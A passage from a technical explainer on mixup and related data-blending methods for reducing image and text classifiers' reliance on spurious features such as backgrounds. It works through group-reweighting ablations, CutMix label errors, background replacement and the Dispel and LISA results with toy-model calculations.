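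The large η on Waterbirds makes sense given the group sizes. For the 56 waterbirds on land to count as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land, they need an average weight of about 62 if the landbirds have weight 1, which corresponds to errors in 77% of the recorded epochs. A mislabelled landbird whose label the network fails to predict in every recorded epoch would have a weight of 81. Han and colleagues acknowledge that UMIX does not account for label noise and may focus too much on noisy examples.

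### How much the blending adds to the weights

These are worst-group accuracies in per cent, from the ablation in the 2023 paper. RMIX is its name for the extended method, here with weights that depend on the size of each group:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixup | No | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Weighting alone | Yes | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
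| UMIX | No | 90.0 | 85.3 | 70.1 |
| RMIX | Yes | 91.6 | 90.6 | 73.3 |

UMIX scores far higher than random mixup on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the weights clearly matter. Its results are weaker evidence for blending, because it leads weighting alone by only one or two points and its accuracy on CelebA varied by 4.1 points between runs. RMIX provides stronger evidence, since its lead of 3.6 to 7.3 points over weighting alone is much larger than the noise. UMIX reached its scores without group labels for the training set, and it beat *Just Train Twice* by three to four points on both datasets.

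But the two rows use different weights. RMIX gives each example from a group of n images the weight exp(C/√n), where C is a constant to tune. With C = 10, a waterbird on land would have a weight of 3.8 and a landbird on land 1.2, a ratio of about 3. With weights inversely proportional to group size, the ratio would be 62. The weighting-alone score on Waterbirds is also identical to the one Yao and colleagues reported for upweighting, so Han and colleagues probably copied it. To isolate the effect of blending, the ablation would need a run with the same weights and tuning but σ = 0, which requires changing only one number in a working implementation.

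The toy model gives no reason to expect a gain from blending. If the exceptions, which are 5% of the photographs, have weight 19, they count as much as the other 95%. With this weighting alone, the least-squares fit gives the background a weight of zero and classifies 84% of each group correctly. Adding random mixup with α = 0.5 gives the background a weight of −0.08 and the bird 0.51, and worst-group accuracy falls to 80%. None of the papers contains this calculation. The background weight turns negative because the partner's bird and background are still correlated, so the fit uses the background to subtract some of the partner's bird. However, the toy model has unlimited data, so it does not test Han and colleagues' argument for blending, which is about memorising a few images.

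Their Waterbirds runs had another protection against memorising, a weight decay of 1, compared with 0.0001 on CelebA. This penalty on large weights did not help ERM in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, but it may well help a network with weighted losses.

UMIX seems less sensitive than *Just Mix Once* to a lack of group labels in the validation set. Choosing the final network by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered its score by 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA. UMIX probably benefits from averaging errors over many epochs instead of relying on a list from one point in training. However, this test apparently changed only how the final network was chosen, and η and the recording period would also need tuning.

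### The generalisation bound

Han and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the weighted loss on the training data and on new data. For ordinary weighted training, the main term grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of input features and n the number of examples. For UMIX, it grows with √(r/n), where r is the rank of the data's weighted covariance matrix, or the number of independent directions in which the data vary. If a million pixels vary in only a thousand such directions, the UMIX bound is much tighter.

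The proof covers generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and uses an approximation of the mixup loss. It bounds a weighted average, so a model could still do badly on a small group. It also gives little guidance on which weights to use, because every set of positive weights gives the same rank. The theorem is best read as a statement about overfitting in general, because it does not distinguish spurious features, such as the background, from relevant ones, such as the bird.

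### Images, hidden representations and patches

Han and colleagues blended whole images on Waterbirds but used two other kinds of mixing elsewhere. On CivilComments they used Manifold Mixup, which passes both examples through part of the network, then blends their representations and their labels. InterpoLL blends only the representations. Text almost requires blending representations rather than inputs, since the average of two words is not a word. If the blending happens just before the final linear step, the toy model applies quite directly, with the network's features in place of a and c. Blending with random partners then leaves a least-squares classifier unchanged, unless it also changes the layers below.

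The CelebA experiments used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Here λ is a fraction of the image's area. If the rectangle covers a quarter of the picture, the class of the image it came from makes up a quarter of the label.

This rule gives a misleading label when the pasted rectangle contains no part of the object. In the four-pixel images from the beginning, waterbird A is on dark water and landbird B is in bright forest. Pasting the first pixel of A into B gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The image now contains the whole landbird and one pixel of water, but its label is 25% "waterbird". A network that recognised the bird and gave "landbird" a probability of 99% would have a loss of 1.16. A network that took the water as evidence for a waterbird and gave "landbird" 75% would reach the minimum loss of 0.56. In such cases, CutMix directly teaches the network the spurious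 link between water and waterbirds.

Patches that miss the bird can be common. If the bird fills a central square whose sides are 40% as long as the picture's, and the patch is a square whose sides are 25% as long, placed at random within the frame, about one patch in four misses the bird.

The problem can arise when images are paired at random. It disappears when both images have the same label, because a patch of forest from another waterbird photograph leaves the label at 100% "waterbird" and adds a useful background. When the images share a background instead, a patch with no bird in it makes the label wrong but does not tie it to the background.

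*PatchMix Augmentation to Identify Causal Features in Few-shot Learning* (2022) takes a more favourable view of patches, arguing that randomly replacing parts of an image breaks the patterns of non-causal features, so they no longer correlate with the label. That is plausible for clues elsewhere in the image, but it does not help when the patch itself shows water and brings the label "waterbird" with it.

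Ordinary accuracy gives no clear ranking of the three kinds of blend. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, list these results for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, in per cent:

| Training | Caltech Birds, 200 species | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 77.7 | 86.3 |
| Whole images | 78.4 | 86.3 |
| Hidden representations | 79.8 | 85.9 |
| Patches | 78.4 | 87.5 |

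Blending hidden representations worked best on birds and worst on cars. None of these scores separates common from unusual backgrounds. UMIX and RMIX don't show what to blend for the best worst-group accuracy either, because they used a different kind of blend on each type of data.

### One coefficient per pixel

A single formula covers all the blends of images. Han and colleagues write it for mixup and CutMix as

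x̃ = M ⊙ xᵢ + (1−M) ⊙ xⱼ

where M is a map with one coefficient for every pixel and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Replacing the background is another choice of M:

| Blend | Coefficient of the first image | Share of the first label |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | λ at every pixel | λ |
| CutMix | 0 inside the rectangle, 1 outside | Area outside the rectangle |
| Background replacement | 1 on the object, 0 elsewhere | 1 |

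With M = (0, 0, 1, 1), the bird from image A appears on the background of image B. The result is (0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5) with the label "waterbird". Both source images are ordinary photographs, but the mixed image shows a waterbird in a bright forest, which belongs to the rarest group.

In the toy model, the new background comes from a randomly drawn partner and is independent of the label, so the correlation falls from 0.90 to zero. This requires no group labels. With the Waterbirds counts, 74% of the images of each kind of bird would have a land background, and waterbirds on land would make up 17% of the training set instead of 1.2%. The partner must come from the whole training set, because drawing it from the same class would leave the correlation at 0.90.

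Separate coefficients for image and label could not achieve this with random partners, because the image coefficient applies equally to the background and the bird. Background replacement can change one without the other only because M contains information about where the bird is.

### Where the mask comes from

A person can draw the masks, a segmentation program can produce them, or the classifier itself can supply a rough guess. *BackMix* (2024) uses masks drawn by a person for ultrasound images of the heart, where text and other marks outside the scanned area can reveal the type of view. It replaces everything outside that area with the same region from another training image. In its experiments, masks for as few as 5% of the images preserved the benefit. The scanned area has a simple shape, so this figure may not hold for images of birds among branches.

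*Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) needs no masks and no group labels in training. It finds the regions of each image that most influence an ordinarily trained (ERM) network, uses them to separate the part that determines the label from the rest, and combines parts of different images. But an ERM network may rely mainly on the background. In a photo of a waterbird on a lake, the most influential region would then be the lake, and treating that region as the object would paste the lake into other images with the label "waterbird". Someone therefore has to check whether the network relies on the object or the background before using these regions.

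Small errors in a mask do limited damage. If a share q of the old background remains, the correlation in the toy model is

0.90q / √(q² + (1−q)²)

which is 0.10 for q = 0.1 and 0.35 for q = 0.3. A real network may be less forgiving, since a thin rim of water around the bird can be enough to recognise a lake. The partner's own bird causes another problem. Unless the pasted bird happens to cover it, the picture contains two birds and only one label, so the program has to remove the second bird first.

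Waterbirds is an unusually easy test for these methods because background replacement that uses the original cut-outs and scenes repeats the dataset's construction without the 95% rule. Success on it is weak evidence that the methods will work on photographs whose masks are uncertain.

Some spurious features have no specific location in the image. *MaskTune* (2022), a method that fine-tunes a network on masked images to make it use other parts of the input, gives the example of a camera or medical device that adds an almost imperceptible colour to the whole picture. No mask can separate this tint from the object. Blending whole images that share a label but come from two cameras can still weaken the link between tint and label, because it averages the tints along with everything else.

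### Blending an image with itself

Islam and colleagues mix an image with parts of itself instead of a second photograph. Their method cuts visually prominent patches from the image, adds a faint fractal pattern, rotates or blurs them, enlarges them to full size and averages them into the same image, leaving the label unchanged. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 81.8% on the 200 bird species, compared with 77.7% without mixing. The full method also applies mixup, CutMix and a related method at random during training.

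The experiments in the paper's main text cover ordinary accuracy, corrupted images, adversarial changes and confidence, but not spurious features or worst-group accuracy. In the toy model, the self-blending part seems to bring no benefit, because a waterbird on water blended with itself is still a waterbird on water, and the correlation remains 0.90. The method chooses patches by visual prominence, and a bright lake can be as prominent as a bird.

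### Repairing a pretrained network

Often the network already exists and retraining it from the start is too expensive. Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, use two sets of data for this case. One is fairly large and contains the spurious correlation. The other is small, with equal numbers from every group. Their method, Dispel, blends each example x from the large set with a random example x′ of the same class from the small one:

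x̃ = (1−s)x + s·x′

The share s of the balanced example is fixed, and the label doesn't change. A second setting is the probability of blending at all, which was 1 on Waterbirds and CelebA. In the main experiments, x and x′ are representations from the pretrained network, and only its last layer trains on the blends.

The best s balances reducing the spurious correlation against overfitting the small balanced set. In the toy model, the correlation falls from 0.90 at s = 0 to 0.64 at s = 0.5 and to zero at s = 1, but at s = 1 the last layer trains only on the balanced set and fits its noise. Xue and colleagues derived this trade-off for ridge regression, where the loss on minority groups first falls and then rises as s increases. The best s is larger when the spurious correlation is stronger. Their experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA show the same pattern, most clearly when the balanced set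 is small.

The natural comparison is DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting), which retrains the last layer on the balanced set only. Worst-group accuracies in per cent, with both sets drawn from half of the validation data:

| Balanced examples per group | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (20 on CivilComments) | DFR | 81.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |
| 10 (20 on CivilComments) | Dispel | 89.4 | 86.6 | 70.0 |
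| As many as available | DFR | 91.8 | 87.3 | 70.1 |
| As many as available | Dispel | 92.8 | 88.5 | 71.0 |

With ten examples per group, blending added 8 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA. With the largest balanced set, the gain was about one point, close to the variation between runs. When both sets came from the training data, DFR reached 90.4% and Dispel 90.2% on Waterbirds with the largest balanced set. The main comparison doesn't include a last layer trained on both sets without blending them, with more weight on the balanced set. Including one would show whether the extra data or the blending produced the gain.

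Dispel can also handle a group that is missing from the training data, which no reweighting method can do because there are no examples to weight. Xue and colleagues removed all non-toxic comments that mention Black people from CivilComments, so the small set contained only toxic comments that mention them. Dispel blended these into comments from both classes and kept those comments' labels, so the mention no longer indicated toxicity. Worst-group accuracy rose from 17.9% to 62.8%, while Group DRO reached 18.4% and DFR 18.2%. However, the blending also puts some toxic content into examples labelled non-toxic, which probably limits how large s can be.

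In a similar case from ImageNet, a network trained to resist adversarial changes recognised 76.9% of cigarette lighters with a flame but only 13.9% of those without one. Xue and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a linear model on images without flames does not fix this, because the weight on "flame" never changes. Dispel instead blends pictures of burning lighters into images of all the other classes, keeping those classes' labels. Accuracy on lighters without a flame rose to 30.3%, compared with 26.4% for fine-tuning without flames, and accuracy on lighters with a flame fell to 61.2%. This halved the gap, but the network still did much worse without the flame.

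### Which combination to try first

The choice of method depends mostly on what information is available. If the masks are reliable and the spurious feature occupies a specific part of the image, background replacement with random partners is the first method to try, once a few dozen composites have been checked for halos and second birds. If there is a pretrained network and only a handful of examples per group, Dispel on the last layer takes little enough compute to try before anything else, with s between 0 and 1 chosen by worst-group validation accuracy.

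UMIX is a reasonable choice for images when there are no masks or training group labels, but it should always be run alongside a version with the same weights and σ = 0. Blending whole images is safer when partners are random, and CutMix is better kept for same-label pairs. For text, the blending has to be done on hidden representations. Weights and selected pairs both increase the minority's influence, so training that uses both should start with η well below 80.

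## When mixing leaves or increases the reliance on a spurious feature

Random mixup did worse than ERM in the Waterbirds experiments of Yao and colleagues, although the least-squares calculation predicted no change. That calculation does not hold for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. Mixup encourages reliance on features that vary little within a class, so such a classifier can shift its weight towards the background. Mixing can also fail when blends have wrong labels or training goes on too long.

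### Why mixup favours features that vary little

Chidambaram and Ge (2025), in *For Better or for Worse?*, studied a linear classifier for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a score w·x from the input values x and the weights w, and turns the score into a probability. It trains on random pairs with the cross-entropy loss. Chidambaram and Ge divide the input values into a set L, which varies little within a class, and a set H, which contains the rest. They prove that for any symmetric distribution of λ that is not a point mass on 0 or 1 (a λ that always has that one value), every w* that minimises the mixup loss satisfies

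‖w*_H‖ < O(‖Σ_L‖)

The left side is the size of the weights on H. Σ_L is the covariance matrix of the values in L after multiplying each example by its label. When the classes are equally common, it measures how much L varies within a class. As this variation shrinks to zero, the weights on H also shrink to zero, however useful H is for classification.

The theorem assumes that L differs between the classes on average and that H varies by at least some minimum amount. It must also exclude a λ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, because that is ordinary training.

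An example from the paper shows the effect with two input values, either of which alone separates the classes perfectly. The strong value ranges from 1 to 10 for one class and from −10 to −1 for the other. The faint value is always 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other.

Weight decay favours the strong value because a classifier can use it with a smaller weight. To give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction using only one value, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the strong value or 10 on the faint one. If it uses both, the smallest weights that work are 0.99 on the strong value and 0.099 on the faint one. More generally, Chidambaram and Ge prove that if H separates the classes better than L in a certain strict sense, at least half of the squared weight goes to H.

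Mixup reverses the preference. An even blend of an example at (3, 0.1) and one at (−7, −0.1) is (−2, 0), with a label halfway between the classes. A classifier that uses only the faint value gives this blend a score of 0 and a probability of 50%, so the loss is 0.693, the lowest possible for that label. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the strong value gives it a score of −2 and a probability of 12%, so the loss is 1.127. For even blends of other pairs with the same two labels, the score from the strong value would differ, but the score from the faint value would still be 0.

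The proof generalises this comparison:

1. Fix λ and the labels of the two examples. The loss is then a convex function of the score, with a curvature that stays above some positive number. Very large weights would break this condition, but mixup rules them out because they give confident predictions on blends with mixed labels.
2. For such a function, the average loss exceeds the loss at the average score by at least a constant times the variance of the score.
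3. The average scores depend only on the average example of each class. The classes differ on average in L, so weights on L alone can produce the best average scores.
4. A classifier that uses only L therefore comes close to the lowest possible loss, and the small variance of L limits the gap. Weights of size ε on H add at least a constant times ε², because H varies within each class. Once L varies little enough, they cost more than they can save.

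The last step bounds ε² by the variance of L, so on its own it gives a bound on ε proportional to the square root of that variance, which is looser than the theorem's bound. The weight on H goes to zero under either bound.

In ERM, a higher score for the right class always lowers the loss, so variation in the scores adds little to the loss as long as every score is high. Chidambaram and Ge prove the same result for label smoothing, which softens the labels but leaves the images unmixed, so softening the labels is enough to produce the effect.

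A uniform background is a feature of this kind. If every waterbird appeared in front of one shade of blue and every landbird in front of one shade of green, the background would not vary within a class, while the birds would still differ in species, size and pose. The Waterbirds dataset only roughly meets this condition, because its lakes and forests vary and 5% of its birds appear on the background that is unusual for their class.

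### The same effect in the toy model

The toy model shows how much this can matter when the background does vary. The average difference between the classes is about the same for the background and the bird, but within a class the background has a variance of 0.19 and the bird a variance of 1. With cross-entropy and no mixing, the best linear classifier has a weight of 2.94 on the background and 2.00 on the bird. It correctly classifies 96% of all photographs but only 32% of waterbirds on land.

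If λ is always 1/2 and partners are random, the best weights are about 2.5 on the background and 0.56 on the bird. Accuracy on waterbirds on land falls below 0.1%, while average accuracy falls by only one point, to 95%. This calculation is not from any of the papers. An even blend is the extreme case, and smaller values of α should give results between these and the results without mixing.

The background's weight is now about 4.5 times the bird's, close to the ratio of 4.7 in the least-squares fit. Squared error already penalises scores that overshoot the label, with or without mixing, which is why mixup had no effect on that fit. With cross-entropy, mixup introduces a similar penalty. This may partly explain why random mixup did worse than ERM on Waterbirds, although a ResNet-50 is very different from a linear classifier with unlimited data.

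### Two tests with a faint clue

Chidambaram and Ge first tested the prediction by training logistic regression on photographs. They used two classes from CIFAR-10, and separately two from CIFAR-100, and scaled the pixel values to mean zero and variance one. In every training image, they overwrote the first input value with +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left this value unchanged in the test images. They tried 20 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 8, where α = 0 is ERM, and 20 strengths of weight decay from 0 to 0.1.

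Mixup had a high test error at every α, while every non-zero weight decay gave a much lower error. (The paper shows the errors only in graphs.) The weights showed that the mixup classifiers relied on the altered value. The test is harsh because it replaces the clue with an ordinary pixel, which is typically about ten times as large, so a single pixel may determine the prediction of a classifier with a large weight on that position.

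The other test used MNIST digits with all ten classes. Chidambaram and Ge gave each class its own background colour in training and permuted the colours among the classes for testing. The colours were very faint, with no channel above 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network was small, with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, and trained for 20 epochs. Mixup again had a high error at every α, and weight decay again did much better at every strength above zero.

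### How far the result reaches

Plain ERM also had a high error in the CIFAR test, so the experiment shows that mixup did not remove the reliance on the clue, but not that mixup increased it. Chidambaram and Ge attribute ERM's failure to their use of the Adam optimiser and to stopping training well before convergence.

The comparison with weight decay is also uneven. Adding a weight decay of 0.0005 to mixup brought no improvement, but the smallest non-zero strength tested without mixup was about 0.005, ten times as large. Mixup might have done better with stronger weight decay. Weight decay alone succeeded on MNIST because the digits were much brighter than the backgrounds, but it did not help ERM in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds.

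Every training image in both tests followed the rule, so there was no minority group. Selective mixup could not have been used, because no two images had the same label but different clues, or the same clue but different labels.

The theorem covers only random pairs, and its mechanism should not apply to selected ones. Same-label pairs have no softened label to penalise variation, and neither kind of selected pair leaves a link between background and label for the classifier to use. Nobody seems to have proved this for cross-entropy, but it is consistent with the low dependence on the background that Yao and colleagues measured for LISA.

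For larger networks, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that the mixup loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the outputs over blends with the same labels. A network can reduce this variance in many ways, so the result does not determine which features it will use. Chidambaram and Ge also measured the within-class variance of the last hidden layer in ResNets trained on the ordinary CIFAR datasets. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced this variance from 198 to 18 and the test error from 8.4% to 5.9%, so a preference for features that vary little may even help when those features are the right ones. For a ResNet-101, the variance was higher with mixup (1,701) than without it (491) and differed widely between runs, yet the error still fell.

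### Why other proofs found that mixup learns several features

In the theory of Midpoint Mixup, mixup learns both features of a class, which seems to contradict this result. Chidambaram and Ge reconcile the two by considering the variance of the classifier's score. In the Midpoint Mixup model, one feature is strong whenever the other is weak, so the score varies less when the classifier uses both features than when it uses only one. They explain a 2023 proof by Zou and colleagues similarly. In that proof, mixup learns a common and a rare feature, but both are fixed for each class, and only the surrounding noise varies.

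The experiments behind Midpoint Mixup had already shown that results depend heavily on the spurious feature. Mixup did well when that feature was a second photograph, different for every training image. Chidambaram and colleagues also tried artificial patterns made from random vectors, but training error went to zero immediately and test error rose almost to chance level, so they could not compare the methods.

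Mixup is therefore most likely to teach a network to use the bird as well as the background when the background is unreliable or varies in strength. It helps less with a spurious feature that looks the same across images, such as a uniform studio backdrop, a hospital scanner's tint or a fixed logo, than with a varied one, such as a collection of different lakes.

### Several spurious features at once

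Waterbirds has only one deliberate spurious feature, but real photographs often have more. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has an urban or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25%.

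They trained a ResNet-50 with each method and reported how far its accuracy fell when a feature was unusual. The table converts these drops to accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Training proportions | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Random mixup | 98.3 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 36.5 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

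Mixup did slightly better than ERM in every column, so it does not always fail as it did in the tests with faint clues. The backgrounds here are varied photographs, and some training images break the rule. The network still misclassified nearly two thirds of the images in which both features were unusual.

CutMix scored 31 points lower than ERM on unusual backgrounds. A likely reason is that some patches contain background but no car. But CutMix made the network slightly less dependent on the extra object, perhaps because patches often cover it.

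Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, swaps backgrounds and objects between classes, trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, and combines the layers' predictions. It requires knowing which features are spurious and being able to edit them.

Correcting for only one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. With labels for the background alone, Group DRO had 91.8% accuracy on unusual backgrounds, compared with 83.2% for ERM, but 69.1% on unusual objects, compared with 86.5% for ERM. Li and colleagues did not test LISA, but the toy model suggests a similar risk. Same-label pairs with different backgrounds are random with respect to the object, so mixing them can strengthen the object's link with the label.

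Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese across the middle. When they added a similar watermark to all validation images, accuracy fell by 26.7 points for an ordinary ResNet-50, 18.6 for a network trained with mixup and 14.8 for one trained with CutMix. When they used each method only to retrain the last layer, the drops were almost equal, at 25.4 points for ERM, 24.9 for mixup and 25.8 for CutMix.

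They also measured how much the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class itself. In the last-layer comparison, the rise was 30 points for ERM and 34 for mixup, which they count as a stronger reliance on the watermark. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is two photographs. Among fully trained networks, the rise was smaller for mixup (38 points) than for ERM (40). The ImageNet results are therefore weak evidence that mixup increases reliance on spurious features. The UrbanCars results for CutMix show an increase much more clearly.

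### Blends with the wrong label

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, illustrate manifold intrusion with a handwritten 1 and a 5 that look like an 8 when blended equally. The blend is labeled half "1" and half "5", while the real 8s in the training set are labeled "8". A classifier cannot fit both labels, so it underfits.

With its default setting, mixup raised the error on four of the eight datasets that Guo and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the error from 25.6% to 21.1% with all the training images, but raised it from 28.5% to 29.4% with a fifth of them. An error of 28.5% is surprisingly low for so little data, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. Guo and colleagues believe that intrusion caused much of the harm, though they did not count how many blends it affected.

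One remedy, AdaMixUp, trains a second network to tell blended images from originals, and uses it to learn mixing proportions that keep the two distinguishable. Its error on CIFAR-100 was 21.0%, compared with 24.8% without the second network. Blending representations near the end of the network instead of images made the second network much worse at recognising blends and raised the error to 22.2%, a result that matters most for text.

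Blends can also contradict one another, as *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out, when different pairs give similar inputs with different labels.

Manifold intrusion is probably less common with bird photographs than with images of digits, because averaging two photographs pixel by pixel rarely produces something that looks like a third real photograph. It also doesn't encourage the model to rely on the background in particular, unlike the label errors from CutMix patches that miss the object.

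### Training for too long

In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that mixup can help for a few hundred epochs and then do harm. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without cropping, flipping or other augmentation. The mixup network's test accuracy declined from about epoch 200, though it stayed ahead of ERM until about epoch 400. ERM showed no such decline. The decline began earlier with 30% of the data, and much later when they added crops and flips.

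They attribute this to errors in the mixed labels. If the true relation between image and label is not linear, the average of two labels is not exactly right for the average of two images. In a simplified regression model, gradient descent first learns the pattern that the correct parts of the labels share. The effect of the errors builds up more slowly and eventually dominates. In a small simulation, the decline began earlier with λ fixed at 1/2 than with a uniform λ, because equal blends have the largest label errors.

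The training loss can mislead here because it cannot reach zero. With a uniform λ and C equally common classes, its lowest possible value is

(C − 1) / (2C)

The factor (C−1)/C is the share of pairs with different labels, and 1/2 is the average loss on such a pair when the network predicts λ exactly. For ten classes the minimum is 0.45. Calculated the same way, the minimum is 0.18 for random pairs on Waterbirds, where the classes are unequal in size, 0.58 for same-background pairs with λ from Beta(2, 2), and zero for same-label pairs. A loss of 0.6 on same-background pairs can therefore mean that training is almost complete.

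Liu and colleagues did not measure accuracy by group. Since the decline comes sooner with less data, accuracy on a group of 56 photographs might start to fall while average accuracy is still rising, but this is a guess.

Switching from mixup to ERM partway through training avoided the decline. Switching too early lost some of the benefit, and switching too late did not prevent the harm. The switch is risky when mixup uses selected pairs, because the unmixed training data still have the full correlation between background and label. Switching to unmixed images with all groups equally common would be safer, although nobody appears to have tested that.

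### Checks that reveal each failure

These signs and checks are more informative than average accuracy:

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup favours a uniform background | Worst-group accuracy falls as α rises | Put each object on a different background and count the changed predictions |
| CutMix links patches of background to labels | Confident predictions on images with no object | Test on backgrounds alone, and count the patches that miss the object |
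| Correcting one feature strengthens another | Accuracy falls where only the other feature is unusual | Measure accuracy for every combination of known features |
| Blends have wrong labels | Accuracy on unmixed training images stays below that of ERM | Look at about a hundred blends next to their labels |
| Training lasts too long | Worst-group accuracy peaks and then falls while the training loss still improves | Measure each group on validation data every few epochs, and save the network each time |

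Background-only images are easy to make for Waterbirds because the original scenes exist without birds. With equal numbers of water and land scenes, a network that ignores the background should predict "waterbird" equally often for both. If the tested network does, this largely rules out reliance on the background.

A failed check is harder to interpret, because an empty scene gives the network only the background to use. In the toy model, both cross-entropy classifiers follow the background on every empty scene, although one correctly classifies 32% of waterbirds on land and the other almost none.

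Swapping the background distinguishes these two cases. In the toy model, moving each bird to the other background changes 67% of predictions without mixing and nearly all with even blends. ImageNet-9, which Li and colleagues used, similarly compares accuracy on objects in front of backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on the same kinds of objects in front of random backgrounds. The cut-outs need checking first because a halo around the object can also change predictions.

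Where editing images is impractical, one can check for reliance on the background by comparing the network's predictions with the background labels, instead of the true labels, on a validation set with balanced groups. A two-class network that ignores the background should agree with these labels about 50% of the time. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that an ERM network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of cases after one epoch and with the extra object in 60.6%. One epoch later, both figures were about 71%. The balance between spurious features can shift this quickly, so the check has to use the saved network that will be deployed.

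## Measuring whether mixing helped

Swapping backgrounds can show that a network relies on them less than before, but not that blending is the reason. LISA blends images and also changes how often the network trains on each group, and either could raise worst-group accuracy. In the results of Yao and colleagues, reweighting the groups without blending achieved 80 to 95% of LISA's gain over ERM. Crediting the rest to blending requires comparing runs that differ only in whether they blend images, and Teney and colleagues point out that earlier studies of selective mixup left this comparison out.

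### How much of LISA's gain reweighting achieves

The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. Reweighting here means ordinary training with more weight on the small groups.

| | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Reweighting, no mixing | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
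| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |
| LISA's gain over ERM | 73.3 | 25.5 | 41.5 | 16.6 |
| Reweighting's gain over ERM | 66.0 | 24.3 | 35.5 | 13.2 |
| Reweighting's share of LISA's gain | 90% | 95% | 86% | 80% |

The published standard deviations give rough 95% confidence intervals for LISA's lead over reweighting: 7.3 ± 1.6 points on Coloured MNIST, 1.2 ± 2.7 on Waterbirds, 6.0 ± 6.0 on CelebA and 3.4 ± 2.2 on CivilComments. The lead on Waterbirds could easily be chance, and LISA's average accuracy there was lower than reweighting's, 91.8% against 95.1%.

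Even a clear lead does not isolate blending. LISA also balances the groups in a different way, and it has an extra setting to tune, p_sel. Random mixup allows a cleaner comparison, because Yao and colleagues ran it both with and without the group weights. The next table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy random mixup added in each case:

| | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
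|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | +3.1 | −7.5 | −1.4 | +11.2 |
| With weights | +5.8 | −2.4 | +4.7 | −3.1 |

On Waterbirds, random mixup lowered the score in both comparisons. On CivilComments, it helped an unweighted network and hurt a weighted one, so the gains from mixup and reweighting are not additive. Reweighting there adds 13.2 points to ERM's score but takes 1.1 points off random mixup's. The shares in the first table therefore depend on starting from ERM. They show how much of LISA's gain the simpler method achieves, which is what someone choosing between the two needs to know, but they do not show how much each part of LISA contributes.

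### Why selecting partners resamples the data

Teney and colleagues studied the two ingredients separately. In their account, a program draws the first example of each pair from the training set in the usual proportions, then picks a partner that satisfies some rule, such as "different class". The network trains on both, so the effective share of each class is the average of its shares among first examples and among partners.

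With two classes, the "different class" rule therefore makes both equally common. For C classes with shares pᵢ, Teney and colleagues give the share of class i among the partners as

p̃ᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) / (C − 1)

Each class's distance from an equal share therefore shrinks to (C−2)/(2(C−1)) of its original size. This factor is zero for two classes, a quarter for three, and just under a half for many. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%.

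The formula assumes that the partner is equally likely to come from any of the other classes. LISA's pseudocode instead draws a random example from everything outside the first example's class, so large classes supply more of the partners. The three shares then become 46%, 39% and 15%. The rarest class still gains, but much less than the theorem implies. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, the two ways of choosing a partner class are equivalent.

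A "different background" rule evens out the backgrounds in the same way. A "same class" rule alone doesn't change any proportions, because the partners have the same class shares as the first examples. Any gain from it must therefore come from blending, which makes it a useful test of whether blending helps. Combining the two rules does resample the data, as the Waterbirds counts for same-label pairs showed.

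Resampling of this kind helps when the test data are more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues call this a "regression toward the mean" and found it in all five datasets they examined. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy creates this effect because it gives a group of 56 training images the same importance as a group of 3,498.

### Selecting pairs without blending them

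Their control, which they call selective sampling, picks pairs exactly as selective mixup does but puts both examples into the batch unblended. It then drops half of the batch at random to keep the batch size the same. This is close to the α → 0 limit of the toy model. Any difference between this control and ERM comes from resampling, and any difference between it and selective mixup comes from blending.

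They ran the control for every combination of "same" and "different" class and background, with nine seeds per method, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | What blending added |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Nothing beyond sampling all groups equally |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | The best pairing rule did better without it |
| Yearbook | Gender in school portraits from different years | A clear gain with same-class pairs |
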